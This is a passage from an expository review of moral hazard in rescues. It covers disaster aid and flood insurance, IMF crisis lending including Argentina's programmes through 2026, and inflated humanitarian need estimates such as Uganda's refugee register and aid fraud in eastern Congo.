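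In their Florida data, Kousky and colleagues found that grants very slightly increased the number of policies, but the increase disappeared once they excluded policies that people were required to buy. Browne and Hoyt did not exclude these policies. They also combined aid to households, businesses and governments for every kind of disaster, and did not account for the fact that insurance itself reduces the need for aid. Kousky (2016), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, points out that the requirement to insure may also explain some of the rise in purchases after hurricanes, which researchers had attributed to people learning from the disaster.

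The increases of 5.2% in policies and 4.6% in total insured value could still be consistent with crowding out, because they imply that the average policy shrank by about 0.6%. That is the same direction as the 2018 finding, although new buyers choosing small policies would also lower the average.

FEMA's public assistance grants, by comparison, pay local governments to clear debris and repair roads and public buildings, so they don't require any household to buy insurance. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that these grants reduce the share of households with flood insurance. In the summary by Landry and colleagues, 10% more public assistance lowered that share by about 1.5% and coverage by about 1.4%, while grants to individuals increased the number of policyholders. This is the pattern to expect if the duty to insure that comes with individual grants is masking charity hazard. It isn't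 obvious why repairing a road would discourage people from insuring a house, but residents may take the repairs as a sign that the federal government will help them too.

The studies disagree about how people cut back on insurance. *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Affect Private Protection Behavior*, a conference paper on counties from 1983 to 2009, reports that both kinds of federal aid reduced the number of policies but not the average coverage per policy. Kousky and colleagues found that aid reduced average coverage but not the number of policies. The two analyses cover different years and use different instruments. The duty to insure complicates both, and nobody knows how many households would drop their policies without it.

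### What people expect

The theory concerns aid people expect, but most of these studies measure aid that has already arrived. Landry and colleagues used a 2010 survey that asked property owners near the Gulf Coast how likely they were to qualify for a home-repair grant after a disaster. Because aid recipients can be required to buy flood insurance, the researchers dropped every household that might have received aid before. About a third of the remaining 548 households had flood insurance.

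People who expected grants were about 8 percentage points more likely to have insurance, but expectations aren't random. Someone who has lived through floods may know more about federal grants and also see more need for insurance. The researchers therefore used instruments again, this time the area's representation on the FEMA subcommittees and recent aid per person in its county.

The result changed sign, and expecting a grant now made a household about 33 percentage points less likely to have insurance, with estimates from 25 to 42 points depending on the method. About 62% of the sample thought a grant reasonably likely, and the 33-point estimate implies that roughly 20% of them had insurance, compared with 53% of everyone else.

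The true size of the effect is very uncertain, because the 95% range for the main estimate runs from 9 to 57 points. County aid is also a questionable instrument. FEMA's grants pay for uninsured damage, so a county where few people buy insurance, for whatever reason, will tend to receive more aid per person. The results held up after controlling for county education, race, age and voting, but other local differences could remain. The national estimate of 817,000 uninsured homes is even less certain, because it applies results from the Gulf Coast, mostly Florida, to the whole country.

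A few studies look at precautions instead of insurance. Landry and colleagues review research that found New York City homeowners were less likely to raise their houses above flood level if they expected federal aid. Among German households, expecting government relief was associated with less flood protection by some tenants but more by homeowners. Deryugina and Kirwan, in *Does the Samaritans Dilemma Matter?*, found that American farmers who could expect a bailout bought less crop insurance and spent less on farm inputs. Farm bailouts are frequent, which probably makes them easier to count on than help after a rare flood.

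### How aid can crowd out insurance and still do good

Hoch (2026), in *Bailing Out Homeowners*, built a model of the US economy to weigh the benefits of disaster relief against the harm from crowding out. In the model, the government gives rebuilding grants and temporarily stops lenders from seizing the homes of people who miss mortgage payments after a disaster. Compared with having no aid, these policies raise the share of losses that private insurance doesn't cover by 36 percentage points and the stock of owner-occupied housing in disaster-prone areas by 14%. Yet people are better off overall, by the equivalent of a 0.25% increase in their consumption.

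These results are compatible because a loss that isn't privately insured can still be publicly insured. If a grant pays for part of a new roof, the homeowner has some protection, even though the loss counts as uninsured. Private insurance in the model also costs more than the average loss it covers, because insurers have expenses, so some of the coverage people give up was expensive for what it provided.

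Even without aid, many homeowners would buy too little insurance, because they can stop paying the mortgage. If a flood destroys a house worth less than the remaining mortgage, the owner may default and leave the lender with much of the loss. The owner loses the home, and lenders charge other borrowers more to cover the risk. Rebuilding grants reduce these defaults, so fewer people have to move and mortgages become cheaper. The 0.25% is net of the costs of the aid, including the extra building in dangerous places.

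Low-income households in high-risk areas benefit most from aid, because it often lets them keep their homes. Low- and middle-income households in safer areas lose, because they help pay for rebuilding elsewhere and face higher house prices. Increasing the size of grants eventually reduces welfare.

These results come from a calibrated model. Hoch chose its settings to match American housing and disasters from 2000 to 2020, then removed the aid and calculated how people would respond. No one has observed the United States without disaster aid. The 36-point effect is also far larger than the 3% fall in coverage that Kousky and colleagues measured. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, since a household that gets a $3,000 grant had probably known for years that grants existed, while Hoch removes the whole system. But the gap means the larger estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions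 about how people choose insurance.

Hoch also tested other ways to spend the same money. Existing grants cover only what private insurance doesn't, so buying insurance means giving up some aid. If a grant pays 40% of uninsured damage, a homeowner with $50,000 of damage gets $20,000 without insurance and nothing with full coverage, so insurance adds only $30,000. Paying the grant regardless of insurance removes this penalty, and it raised welfare by a further 0.21%.

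Spending the money on subsidies for private insurance instead lowered welfare by 0.18%. This need not contradict Stephen Coate's argument for giving poor people insurance instead of cash, because the government in Coate's model provides the insurance outright. In Hoch's model, the government only lowers the price, and many poor households in risky areas still don't buy insurance. After a major disaster, they default and lose their homes.

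## Does IMF crisis lending encourage reckless borrowing and lending?

If the prospect of rescue makes governments careless, it is most likely to do so in currency crises, because money can repair much of the damage and the IMF can lend billions of dollars within weeks.

### How an IMF rescue works

A government needs an IMF rescue when it owes more foreign currency over the next few months than it holds, and investors refuse to renew its loans. It asks the IMF for a loan and negotiates a programme of policy changes, such as a smaller budget deficit. If the Executive Board approves, the IMF pays part of the money at once and the rest in instalments. Before each instalment, staff review whether the government has met the programme's conditions, and the Board can waive any that the government missed. The government pays interest and usually has between three and ten years to repay.

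An IMF crisis loan helps both the borrowing government and its creditors. The government can cut spending more gradually, and it has the dollars to repay investors whose bonds fall due during the programme. Either side might behave differently if it expected a rescue. In debtor moral hazard, a government runs bigger deficits or holds smaller reserves because it expects the IMF to lend. In creditor moral hazard, investors lend to governments at interest rates too low for the risk because they expect to be repaid with the IMF's money.

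### The critics' case, from Mexico to the Meltzer Commission

Mexico devalued its currency in December 1994 and soon couldn't renew its short-term, dollar-linked government bonds. The United States and the IMF led a rescue of about $50 billion, and bondholders got all their money back. Over the next two years, investors put much more money into developing countries and accepted lower spreads, the extra interest a bond pays over a safe bond, usually one from the US Treasury.

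Critics concluded that investors had learned to count on the IMF. Large loans to Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea in 1997 strengthened that view. According to Dreher's (2004) review of the evidence, *Does the IMF cause moral hazard?*, the economist Charles Calomiris thought creditor moral hazard was the most harmful kind because it removes foreign banks' reason to avoid risky countries.

Critics also doubted that loan conditions disciplined borrowers. The Cato Journal article *IMF subsidies cancellations resumptions new empirical evidence* found that when the IMF cancelled a programme because a government had broken its promises, a new one tended to follow very soon.

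The US Congress set up a commission on the subject in 1998, chaired by the economist Allan Meltzer. In 2000 its majority recommended that the IMF make only short-term loans at penalty interest rates, and normally only to countries that had qualified in advance, for instance by keeping their banks well capitalised.

The boom after the Mexican rescue is weak evidence for the critics, though. Much of the new money was direct investment in factories and companies, which an IMF loan is less likely to protect than bonds or bank loans. Even with the rescue, Mexico's output fell by about 6% in 1995, and few governments would risk that on purpose.

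### Who pays for the rescue

Olivier Jeanne and Jeromin Zettelmeyer, then economists at the IMF, made a more basic objection in 2001. Governments nearly always repay the IMF, usually before they repay anyone else. The international community therefore gives away very little, and the borrowing country's own taxpayers bear most of the cost of paying off its investors.

Suppose a government owes foreign investors 100 and has a 10% chance of a crisis each year. Without the IMF, investors would recover 40 in a crisis, so they would lose an average of 6 a year and charge a spread of roughly 6 percentage points. If the IMF would lend the government 40 in a crisis and the government would pass all of it to the investors, they would recover 80. Their average loss would fall to 2 a year, and the spread would fall to about 2 points.

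The government saves 4 a year in interest but takes on a 10% chance each year of owing the IMF 40, which also averages 4 a year, so its taxpayers pay for their own insurance. Investors charge less interest, but nobody has shifted a loss onto foreigners, so the lower spread isn't a sign of moral hazard.

A subsidy arises only if the IMF charges less than its risk justifies. The Cato Journal article reports one estimate that, during the Asian crisis, the IMF's interest rate was below the market yield on developing countries' bonds by 5.7 percentage points in 1997 and 9.5 in 1999. On a $10 billion loan, a 5.7-point gap would save the borrower $570 million a year. But much of that gap compensates private investors for the risk of default, and the IMF bears far less of that risk. The true subsidy must therefore be a good deal smaller, although Dreher notes one other estimate somewhat larger than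 Jeanne and Zettelmeyer's.

In a 2004 paper, Jeanne and Zettelmeyer set out two conditions for the argument to hold: the IMF must charge a fair rate, and the borrowing government must act in its taxpayers' long-run interest. The second condition is much harder to believe. A president who faces an election next year can spend the borrowed money now and leave a successor to repay the IMF. In *A Theory of International Crisis Lending and IMF Conditionality*, moral hazard can arise if governments give too little weight to the costs of a crisis, or if a crisis in one country spreads to others. The model's remedy is to make IMF loans depend on what a government did to prevent the crisis.

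### What investors did after Russia defaulted

In July 1998 the IMF approved a large loan to Russia. Many investors had assumed that Western governments would not let a nuclear power go bankrupt. On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying its treasury bills, and the IMF did not lend it more money in response.

*How Do Official Bailouts Affect the Risk of Investing in Emerging Markets?* (Dell'Ariccia, Schnabel and Zettelmeyer, 2006) treated this refusal as a natural experiment. If investors had been counting on rescues, the refusal should have led them to expect fewer, and the price of other countries' bonds should have changed.

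The reasoning is easiest to follow with a formula. Let *θ* be the chance of a crisis and *λ* the share of their money that investors expect to recover in one. To break even, they need a spread of roughly *θ*(1 − *λ*). A rescue raises *λ*. Suppose investors expected to recover 80% before Russia's default and only 40% afterwards:

| | Spread for a country with 5% crisis risk | Spread for a country with 20% crisis risk | Gap |
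|---|---|---|---|
| **Investors expect to recover 80%** | 1 point | 4 points | 3 points |
| **Investors expect to recover 40%** | 3 points | 12 points | 9 points |

Spreads rise in every country, and they rise more in risky countries than in safe ones. Each extra percentage point of crisis risk now adds 0.6 points to the spread instead of 0.2, so investors have more reason to study a country's debts and reserves.

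*Moral Hazard and International Crisis Lending* (Dell'Ariccia, Zettelmeyer and Schnabel, 2002), an earlier version of the study, reported strong evidence of all three changes. The researchers used spreads on new bonds from 54 countries and on traded bonds from 21. They left out the months of greatest turmoil, then estimated how spreads depended on economic conditions, politics and credit ratings before and after the crisis. In many countries, the relationship after the crisis implied significantly higher spreads for the same conditions. It also implied that spreads varied more across countries in every month. Almost all the individual effects moved in the predicted direction, though only some were statistically significant.

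Russia's default is a better test of moral hazard than the Mexican rescue. A rescue usually follows a shock that makes investors more nervous, which can hide any reassurance they get from IMF lending. This may be why the same method showed no increase in moral hazard after the Mexican or Asian rescues. By mid-1998, investors already knew that developing countries could collapse, and rating agencies had downgraded Russia months earlier. Investors therefore probably learned less about those risks from Russia's default.

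But markets suffered other shocks in 1998. The IMF (1999) reported that interest-rate spreads between safe and risky borrowers in rich countries had begun to widen before Russia defaulted. In mid-September, the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. *International Contagion Effects from the Russian Crisis and the LTCM Near-Collapse* tracked daily bond spreads in twelve countries and found that both events spread turbulence to other countries, rich and poor.

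Leaving out the worst months solves only part of this problem, because the shocks could have made investors more cautious for years. Greater caution would widen the gap between countries. If investors demanded twice as much compensation for every risk, the spreads of 1 and 4 points in the table would become 2 and 8, and the gap would double with no change in what anyone expected from the IMF. Investors could also have learned from the default how badly a government might treat them. And the IMF hadn't given up on rescues. It helped arrange a very large one for Brazil before the end of the year.

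Other researchers got mixed results from the same episode. Dreher describes one study that confirmed the Russian finding and another that found moral hazard rose after the Mexican rescue and did not fall after the Russian default. In *IMF Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Lee and Shin (2004) extended the Dell'Ariccia method and found no strong evidence of a general change after August 1998.

The Russian test makes it plausible that investors had been relying on rescues, but the year was too eventful to say how much.

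### The evidence on governments

Dreher lists 20 studies, 16 of which found at least some results consistent with moral hazard, and concludes that there is considerable evidence for it among bond investors. The count overstates the case, because many of the 16 can't distinguish moral hazard from the effects of a successful rescue. For example, shares in British banks with loans to developing countries rose after good news about IMF lending. Investors may have expected either a bailout or an end to the crisis.

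Only four of the studies look at governments. The results of all four support debtor moral hazard, but each can also be explained without it. Dreher and Vaubel compared 94 countries between 1975 and 1997 and found that governments ran smaller deficits when they had used up more of their available IMF credit. They may have become more careful because less help remained. But governments that have already borrowed a lot are also under more IMF conditions, which usually require smaller deficits.

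In *International financial rescues and debtor country moral hazard*, Prasanna Gai and Ashley Taylor studied what happened when the IMF gained new ways to make very large loans in the late 1990s. Countries became more likely to borrow from it, especially those whose collapse would most hurt the world financial system and who therefore had the most reason to expect help. But the IMF had introduced the new loans because crises were getting bigger, so the need for them may have risen at the same time.

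*The IMF as a Biased Global Insurance Mechanism*, a later study covering 1980 to 2010, found that states with more political influence over the IMF held smaller reserves and had more frequent financial crises. It also examined Taiwan, which had no prospect of IMF help after losing its membership in 1980. Taiwan then built up far larger reserves than comparable economies and ran very cautious financial policies. But it had also just lost diplomatic recognition from Washington and faced a hostile neighbour, so it had other reasons to save. Still, the study's findings are better evidence than a fall in spreads, because smaller reserves and more crises are the harm that moral hazard is supposed to cause.

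### Which countries get rescued

If powerful members steer IMF loans toward friendly countries, those countries have less reason to be careful. Steinwand and Stone, reviewing research on the IMF, note that some critics accuse it of encouraging dependency and others of serving investors and powerful countries. Both criticisms could be right if the IMF is lenient only with well-connected borrowers.

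Political scientists have tested whether the IMF is more lenient toward countries that its powerful members favour. Strom Thacker found in 1999 that developing countries were more likely to get an IMF loan after their votes at the UN had moved closer to those of the United States. But this doesn't prove that votes were traded for loans, because a country that elects a market-minded president may both vote with Washington more often and be readier to sign an IMF programme. In a 2004 study of Africa, Randall Stone found that the IMF enforced its conditions less strictly against countries with influential patrons among its rich members.

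Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland used a better test in 2009, with data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004. Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council go to elected members for two-year terms. A seat makes a country's vote more valuable to the United States and other powers, but when a country gets one has little to do with its foreign currency reserves. They found that countries were more likely to be in IMF programmes while they held a seat, after adjusting for economic and political factors. They also found some evidence that these programmes had fewer conditions attached. Governments choose when to stand for election, so the timing isn't fully random, but it is hard to think of an economic reason for the pattern.

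Investors seem to have taken countries' connections to the IMF into account. Lee and Shin measured these connections by each country's financial stake in the IMF, the number of its nationals on the staff, and how closely its UN votes matched those of the biggest shareholders. Between 1998 and 2000, the spreads of well-connected countries depended less on their economic condition than those of other countries. We would expect this if investors thought well-connected countries would get help anyway, and the pattern persisted after the refusal to rescue Russia. But the comparison covers only 16 countries, and those with large stakes in the IMF also tend to have large economies, which investors may trust for other reasons.

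### Exceptional access

The IMF limits how much each member can borrow. The limit is a multiple of the member's quota, which is its financial stake in the Fund. A country can now normally borrow up to 200% of its quota in a year and 600% in total. The biggest rescues have gone far beyond the limits of their time. In 2002, after a failed rescue of Argentina, the Board set four tests for any loan above the limits:

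- The country faces exceptional pressure on its foreign currency.
- Its public debt is very likely to be sustainable, meaning that it can keep paying without an implausible effort.
- It has good prospects of borrowing from private investors again.
- Its programme has a reasonably strong chance of success, including politically.

The debt test was meant to stop the IMF from lending to countries that needed to renegotiate with their creditors instead. An IMF loan to such a country pays off the investors whose bonds fall due first and leaves the other investors with a government that owes more to the IMF, which it must repay before them.

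The IMF weakened the test in May 2010, when it would have blocked a loan to Greece that powerful members wanted. IMF staff could not say that Greece's debt was very likely to be sustainable, as the test required. European governments opposed a restructuring, partly because banks in their countries held Greek bonds. The Board added an exemption for crises that threatened to spread internationally and approved the loan at the same meeting. Two years later Greece restructured its debt anyway, imposing heavy losses on private creditors.

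This is another case of time inconsistency. The IMF had written its rule in advance, but refusing to lend to Greece might have set off bank failures across Europe, so keeping the rule looked worse at the time than breaking it.

The Board replaced the exemption in 2016 with a middle category. If a country's debt is sustainable but not with high probability, the IMF can make an exceptional loan when other financing reduces the risk enough. Creditors might agree to be repaid later, but no agreement is required if the IMF judges that enough of them will stay invested anyway. The revised rule therefore depends heavily on a forecast of what nervous investors will do.

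### Argentina

Argentina tested the new rule two years later. Investors began to abandon the peso in the spring of 2018, and in June the IMF approved a $50 billion loan, which it raised to about $57 billion in October. The loan was the largest in the IMF's history, at 1,277% of Argentina's quota when the normal ceiling was 435%. Staff placed the country's debt in the middle category, and the Board approved the loan without asking creditors to wait longer for repayment.

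The forecast was wrong. Investors and Argentine savers kept moving money out, and the programme collapsed in August 2019 after the IMF had paid about $44 billion. The IMF's own evaluation, published in January 2022, concluded that the programme had failed to restore confidence. It identified debt restructuring and controls on capital outflows as potentially critical measures, but the Argentine government had ruled both out. Investors who still held the government's foreign bonds in 2020 had to accept new ones worth around 55 cents on the dollar, while those who had left earlier did much better.

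Investors lent Argentina huge sums in 2016 and 2017, before its record IMF rescue, and even bought a bond due in 100 years. Argentina had no IMF programme at the time and had been on bad terms with the Fund for most of the previous decade, so few of these investors can have been counting on a rescue of that size. They seem to have been too optimistic about a new government, which is enough to explain their reckless lending without creditor moral hazard.

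Argentina's case also qualifies the claim that governments nearly always repay. In 2022 the IMF approved another loan, of about $44 billion, mostly so that Argentina could meet its payments on the first one. In April 2025 it approved a further $20 billion and paid out $12 billion immediately, although Argentina still owed it about $40 billion. The IMF hasn't lost money, but a debt that a government keeps repaying with new loans from the same lender is not quite as safe as the loans in Jeanne and Zettelmeyer's argument. Each new loan also increases what the IMF would lose if Argentina defaulted, which makes it harder to refuse the next one.

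Argentina missed the new programme's target for foreign reserves within months, and the Board excused the miss. After investors sold the peso again that autumn, the US Treasury agreed in October 2025 to a $20 billion swap line, which let Argentina's central bank exchange pesos for dollars and reverse the exchange later. The Treasury also bought pesos directly. The money came from the same Treasury fund that had helped rescue Mexico in 1995.

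Before Argentina's midterm elections, President Trump warned that the United States would not be generous if the party of his ally, President Javier Milei, lost. The party won. Argentina used about $2.5 billion of the swap line and repaid it by January 2026. American taxpayers lost nothing on it, so there was little subsidy in Jeanne and Zettelmeyer's sense. But political favouritism is rarely stated this openly. Researchers who study UN votes have to infer it from hundreds of loans.

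IMF staff and Argentina's government agreed on the programme's third review on 27 October 2026. The agreement would release about $900 million, but the IMF's Board must still approve the payment (Neves, 2026, *Acordo abre caminho para o FMI liberar US$ 900 milhões à Argentina*). The Board will meet in mid-December, according to La Capital's *El FMI se reunirá a mediados de diciembre para habilitar el desembolso* (2026).

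The IMF had meanwhile cut the programme's 2026 target for the primary surplus, the budget balance before interest payments, from 2.2% of national output to 1.4%, as Morales (2026) reports in *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target*. Staff then praised a surplus of 1.4%, according to 24EcoNews' *IMF approves Argentina disbursement as political doubts eclipse macro gains* (2026). Cutting the target could be the leniency that critics complain of, but it could also be sensible in a weak economy. MercoPress' *The IMF urges Argentina to “stay the course” despite doubts over growth* (2026) reports that the Argentine press was warning of a possible recession by October.

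Reserves are a better sign of whether the government is relying on another rescue, because holding them is costly and a government sure of help would hold fewer. Argentina bought nearly $16 billion of foreign currency in the first ten months of 2026. An IMF spokeswoman said in November that Argentina had exceeded the programme's reserve targets but still needed a stronger external position, according to M24Digital's *El FMI pidió acumular más reservas y respaldó el rumbo económico* (2026). Building up reserves this way suggests the government isn't counting on another rescue, although the IMF's conditions required much of the effort.

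Investors are watching politics more than reserves. According to 24EcoNews, bond prices in October implied a 50% chance that Milei would win re-election in 2027, down from almost 88% three months earlier. Investors may fear that a successor would spend more and repay less debt. But after the swap line, they also have reason to think that Washington's help depends on who is president of Argentina, and it isn't possible to separate the two fears using bond prices.

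## Do governments and agencies exaggerate emergencies to get more help?

Relief donors rely on estimates of how many people are hungry, homeless or displaced, and many of the people who supply those estimates would gain from a high number. The estimates are also harder to check than a government's claim that it is running out of dollars, which IMF staff can compare with the central bank's accounts.

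### From a village alert to a UN appeal

A displacement figure often begins with a village chief or local official who reports that several hundred families have arrived. Aid workers visit and assess their needs. Specialists in food, water, health and shelter combine these assessments with surveys and government population figures. The UN agencies and charities in the country then agree on one national number of people in need and base their appeal on it.

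A high initial estimate of the number of people in need brings more aid to a chief's village, and whoever controls the list of recipients can sell places on it. The host government gets foreign currency, jobs and clinics, and perhaps some diplomatic credit. Aid agencies get bigger budgets, and their staff may also sincerely want to help more people, which makes generous assumptions in the estimate easy to defend.

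Governments and agencies also have reasons not to exaggerate. Donors may stop funding an agency they catch inflating its figures, and a government may not want the world to know that its people are starving.

### Why half-funded appeals invite padding

Suppose an agency needs $100 million and expects donors to pay half of whatever it requests. An honest appeal raises $50 million, and an appeal for $200 million raises the full amount. If donors pay a share *f* of every appeal, an agency has to request 1/*f* times what it needs.

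Padding works less well when everyone does it. Suppose two countries each need $100 million, and donors divide $100 million between them in proportion to their requests:

| Requests ($ million) | A receives | B receives | Share of appeals funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A 100, B 100** | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| **A 200, B 100** | 67 | 33 | 33% |
| **A 200, B 200** | 50 | 50 | 25% |

When two countries compete for a fixed pool of aid, each gets more by doubling its request, whatever the other does. If both double, they receive the same money as before, but the published need is twice as large and the share that gets funded falls by half. That lower share gives planners even more reason to pad the next appeal. Donors may start to discount every request, which would hurt honest countries the most.

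Real donors favour some crises over others, and many set their budgets before the appeals come out, so padding an appeal brings a smaller reward than in the example. Padding is also hard to detect when it consists of a generous estimate of the cost per person. The best-documented cases involve headcounts, because investigators can check them by counting people.

### Uganda's missing refugees

Uganda hosts more refugees than any other country in Africa. The Office of the Prime Minister keeps the register, and aid agencies use it to plan. According to a UN audit described in The EastAfrican's *UN audit unearths more rot in Uganda refugee program*, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, paid the government $14.6 million between 2015 and 2017 to set up and run a registration system, but rarely had access to the data it needed for checks. Uganda's Economic Policy Research Centre writes that the Prime Minister's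 office shared no registration data for nearly three years.

The government and UNHCR acknowledged in Daily Monitor's *We found inflated refugee numbers but we know why* that officials and agencies had worried about Uganda's refugee figures for some time. The scandal broke in February 2018, after a spot check in Kampala found only 7,000 refugees. Africanews' *UN welcomes investigations into Uganda's refugee fraud allegations* (2018) gives the official figure as 19,000, but other reports give 26,000, with 19,000 missing. The check probably covered only some of the city's refugees, since a fuller count in April confirmed 55,812 refugees in urban areas.

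The government and UNHCR then verified refugees across the country with biometric equipment, which recognises people by physical features such as fingerprints. The register listed 1,444,856 people on 1 March 2018. By the end of October, staff had verified 1,092,213 of them, according to a joint statement by the government and UNHCR (2018). The old figure was 32% higher than the verified one. At Imvepi, a settlement in the north-west, the register listed 127,325 refugees but staff found 53,856, according to Daily Monitor's *Government, UN probe finds inflated refugee figures*.

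The joint statement gives reasons for most of the closed records:

| What happened to the missing 352,643 | People |
|---|---|
| **Relatives did not know where they were** | 158,533 |
| **Returned home, according to relatives** | 34,174 |
| **Registered more than once** | 9,481 |
| **Died** | 3,931 |
| **Ugandan citizens** | 1,489 |
| **Other closed records** | 47,882 |
| **No explanation** | 97,153 |

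Subtracting the closures with listed reasons from the total leaves 47,882 others, which apparently come from the recount of urban refugees.

Only the duplicates and the Ugandan citizens, about 3% of the gap, clearly should never have been on the register. Another 11% were people who had died or gone home, as happens with any list that isn't updated. The other 86% could be invented names or refugees who had moved away.

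There is some evidence that some registrations were invented. Children aged 3 to 12 made up 40% of the absentees whom relatives reported. Registration staff don't take fingerprints from children under five, so a family could register the same child repeatedly to get more aid. During the verification, staff also turned away about 35,000 people who had already verified elsewhere or were impersonating someone. EPRC concluded that there had been repeat registrations and some "ghosts". *The illegal economy of refugee registration* (Ogeno and O'Byrne, 2018) examines the buying and selling of registrations.

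But there are also innocent explanations. Uganda received an average of 2,000 refugees a day in 2016 and 2017, and up to 8,000 on several days. About 80,000 people may since have gone back to South Sudan. Urban refugees received no humanitarian aid, so some had little reason to turn up and be counted.

It is still unclear whether senior officials inflated the register on purpose. The government suspended its commissioner for refugees and three of his staff over allegations that they colluded with UN staff to invent names, according to the South China Morning Post's *Uganda officials made 300,000 refugees and pocketed millions*. The government and UNHCR maintained that the discrepancies did not appear deliberate, but both had an interest in that conclusion. Titeca (2022), in *Who depends on whom*, argues that Uganda's reputation as a model host had made them dependent on each other, because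 the government needed the aid and UNHCR could cite Uganda as proof that its policies worked.

If the refugee register was inflated to make up for underfunding, the attempt failed. By November 2018 donors had paid 42% of that year's response plan, according to a statement by charities in Finn Church Aid's *Verification exercise confirms Uganda hosts Africa's largest refugee population* (2018). At that rate, a planner would have had to request about 2.4 times the true need to cover it. If the plan's costs rose in proportion to the register, the donations would still have covered only about 56% of the planned amount for each verified refugee.

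The verification cost $11 million, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *How Uganda and UNHCR failed refugees*. That is about $31 for each name removed, less than a year's food for one person, so the verification was probably worth the money if people had been drawing rations under even a modest share of those names. The joint statement contains no estimate of how much aid was collected this way.

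Few people faced consequences for the inflated refugee count. UNHCR transferred its head in Uganda, and in December 2018 the heads of mission of 16 donor countries called for prosecutions. Germany, Britain and Japan suspended funding, according to The New Times' *Germany, UK, Japan suspend refugee funding to Uganda over corruption* (2019). Also in December 2018, a Ugandan court convicted two refugee officials of false accounting, but that case, the High Court of Uganda's *Uganda v Moses Papa & 3 Ors* (2018), concerned government money from 2014, not the refugee register.

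In June 2026 investigators arrested a later commissioner from the same office and five other officials over alleged extortion during registration (Etukuri, 2026, *Six officers arrested by IGG over refugee scandal were under probe*). Prosecutors have since charged the commissioner with abuse of office (Eagle Online, 2026, *OPM refugee commissioner, ICT officer remanded over abuse of office*). If the extortion allegation is true, genuine refugees who couldn't pay may have stayed off the register, which would make the count too low.

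### False alarms in eastern Congo

In the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, the exaggeration began before anyone had drawn up an aid register. Fighting there repeatedly displaces people, and aid agencies' rapid-response programmes hand out cash or goods soon after an alert.

A commentary in The Elephant describes a scheme in which local leaders exaggerated how many people had fled. Business people bribed aid workers to register hundreds of people who had not fled, then collected the payments and shared them with the leaders.

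The charity Mercy Corps discovered the fraud through an internal investigation in 2018. Holland reported for Reuters in June 2020 that it estimated its loss at about $639,000 and dismissed staff who had taken part or had failed to report what they knew. At least 19 employees were involved, according to The Elephant. Mercy Corps could not dismiss the leaders and traders. Britain withdrew its money from the funding pool behind the programme in January 2019, and the pool closed some months later, so the fraud may also have harmed some genuinely displaced people.

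Aid agencies in Congo then commissioned a wider review, the *Operational Review of Exposure to Corrupt Practices in Humanitarian Aid Implementation Mechanisms*. Henze, Grünewald and Parmar (2020) consulted 402 people, including aid workers, suppliers, officials and displaced families. They concluded that false or exaggerated alerts were a serious risk and that local people most likely worked with aid staff to produce them.

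Agencies normally accepted an alert if three sources had raised it, without asking how credible or different those sources were. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of confirming a false alarm. The chance that all three confirm it is 0.1% if they are independent, but still 10% if they all take instructions from the same chief.

A false alert that passed this check was very likely to bring aid. People interviewed for the review said that aid had followed an assessment almost every time. Communities also knew which answers the standard questionnaires required, and the assessment teams were often too rushed or too junior to look further.

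Henze and colleagues found that corruption was more likely when agencies had less time for checks. But families who have just fled may be sleeping outdoors and unable to wait for a thorough investigation. The reviewers proposed more senior staff in the field and better checks on sources, and they wanted donors to be more flexible about spending deadlines.

Nobody knows how much of the reported displacement in eastern Congo was false. The reviewers did not investigate individual cases, and agencies let them see few internal audits. Mercy Corps' estimated loss was about 0.1% of the $580 million in humanitarian funding that Congo received in an average year, but that figure covers only one agency, and Mercy Corps believed that others running cash programmes might have lost money the same way.

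### How agencies check the numbers

Biometric registration is the most direct check on duplicate names. By early 2018, UNHCR had used its system to register 4.4 million refugees in 48 countries (UNHCR 2018). Fingerprints can show whether someone has registered twice, but not whether they need help. Fingerprinting also works poorly for young children. Genuine refugees who miss the verification may lose aid, though Uganda gave latecomers two extra months.

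Satellite images let analysts count shelters in places they can't visit. They then multiply the count by an assumed number of people per shelter, which introduces a large error. For 200,000 shelters, assuming six people in each instead of five raises the estimate from 1 million to 1.2 million. The method also misses displaced people who stay with relatives or other local families, as many in eastern Congo do.

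For national appeals, the UN and its partners use the Joint Intersectoral Analysis Framework, a shared method for combining estimates from different fields. In each area, analysts start with the highest estimate from any field. If 60,000 people need food and 40,000 need clean water, the starting figure is 60,000, because adding the two would count many people twice.

Taking the highest figure can inflate the total even when everyone is honest. Suppose five fields each have a true figure of 100,000, and their estimates typically miss by 20,000 in either direction. The highest of the five will average about 123,000. But if the people who lack water are not the people who lack food, the highest figure leaves some of them out. Analysts review the result, but they have no formula for calculating how far the two groups overlap.

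The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) ranks the severity of hunger in five phases. An area is in famine, the fifth and worst phase, when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, about 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and disease kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day. A committee of independent experts reviews any proposed finding of famine. But governments usually take part in the ordinary analyses, and fighting can prevent anyone from weighing children or counting deaths.

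Governments have pressed for lower IPC figures as well as higher ones. Ethiopia rejected findings of famine conditions in Tigray in 2021, and Sudan suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, just before experts reported that famine had spread. Erin Lentz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that IPC analyses had missed about one in five people in urgent need of food. Many areas fell just below the 20% threshold for the "crisis" phase, which suggests that analysts were cautious when the evidence was mixed.

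The funding cuts have since changed what the headline numbers mean. In June 2025 OCHA singled out $29 billion, for 114 million people, as the most urgent part of an appeal of more than $44 billion. The UN's count of people in need fell from 305 million for 2025 to 239 million for 2026, after planners narrowed the definition of who counts. The world's crises had not eased by anything close to a fifth, so the fall is poor evidence of whether people were better off.

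A narrower appeal leaves agencies less room to inflate the total, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate severity. When money goes first to the worst-hit districts, an agency gains more by having a district classified as severe than by adding people to its list.

### Governments that don't ask for help

Governments in poorer countries usually don't ask for foreign help after large disasters, which suggests that they don't generally exaggerate emergencies to get aid. Grossman (2024), in *No relief*, examined 319 floods and 245 droughts in these countries between 1989 and 2019, each affecting at least 1% of the population. Governments asked for foreign help after only 27% of them. After more than half, they neither asked for help nor declared an emergency.

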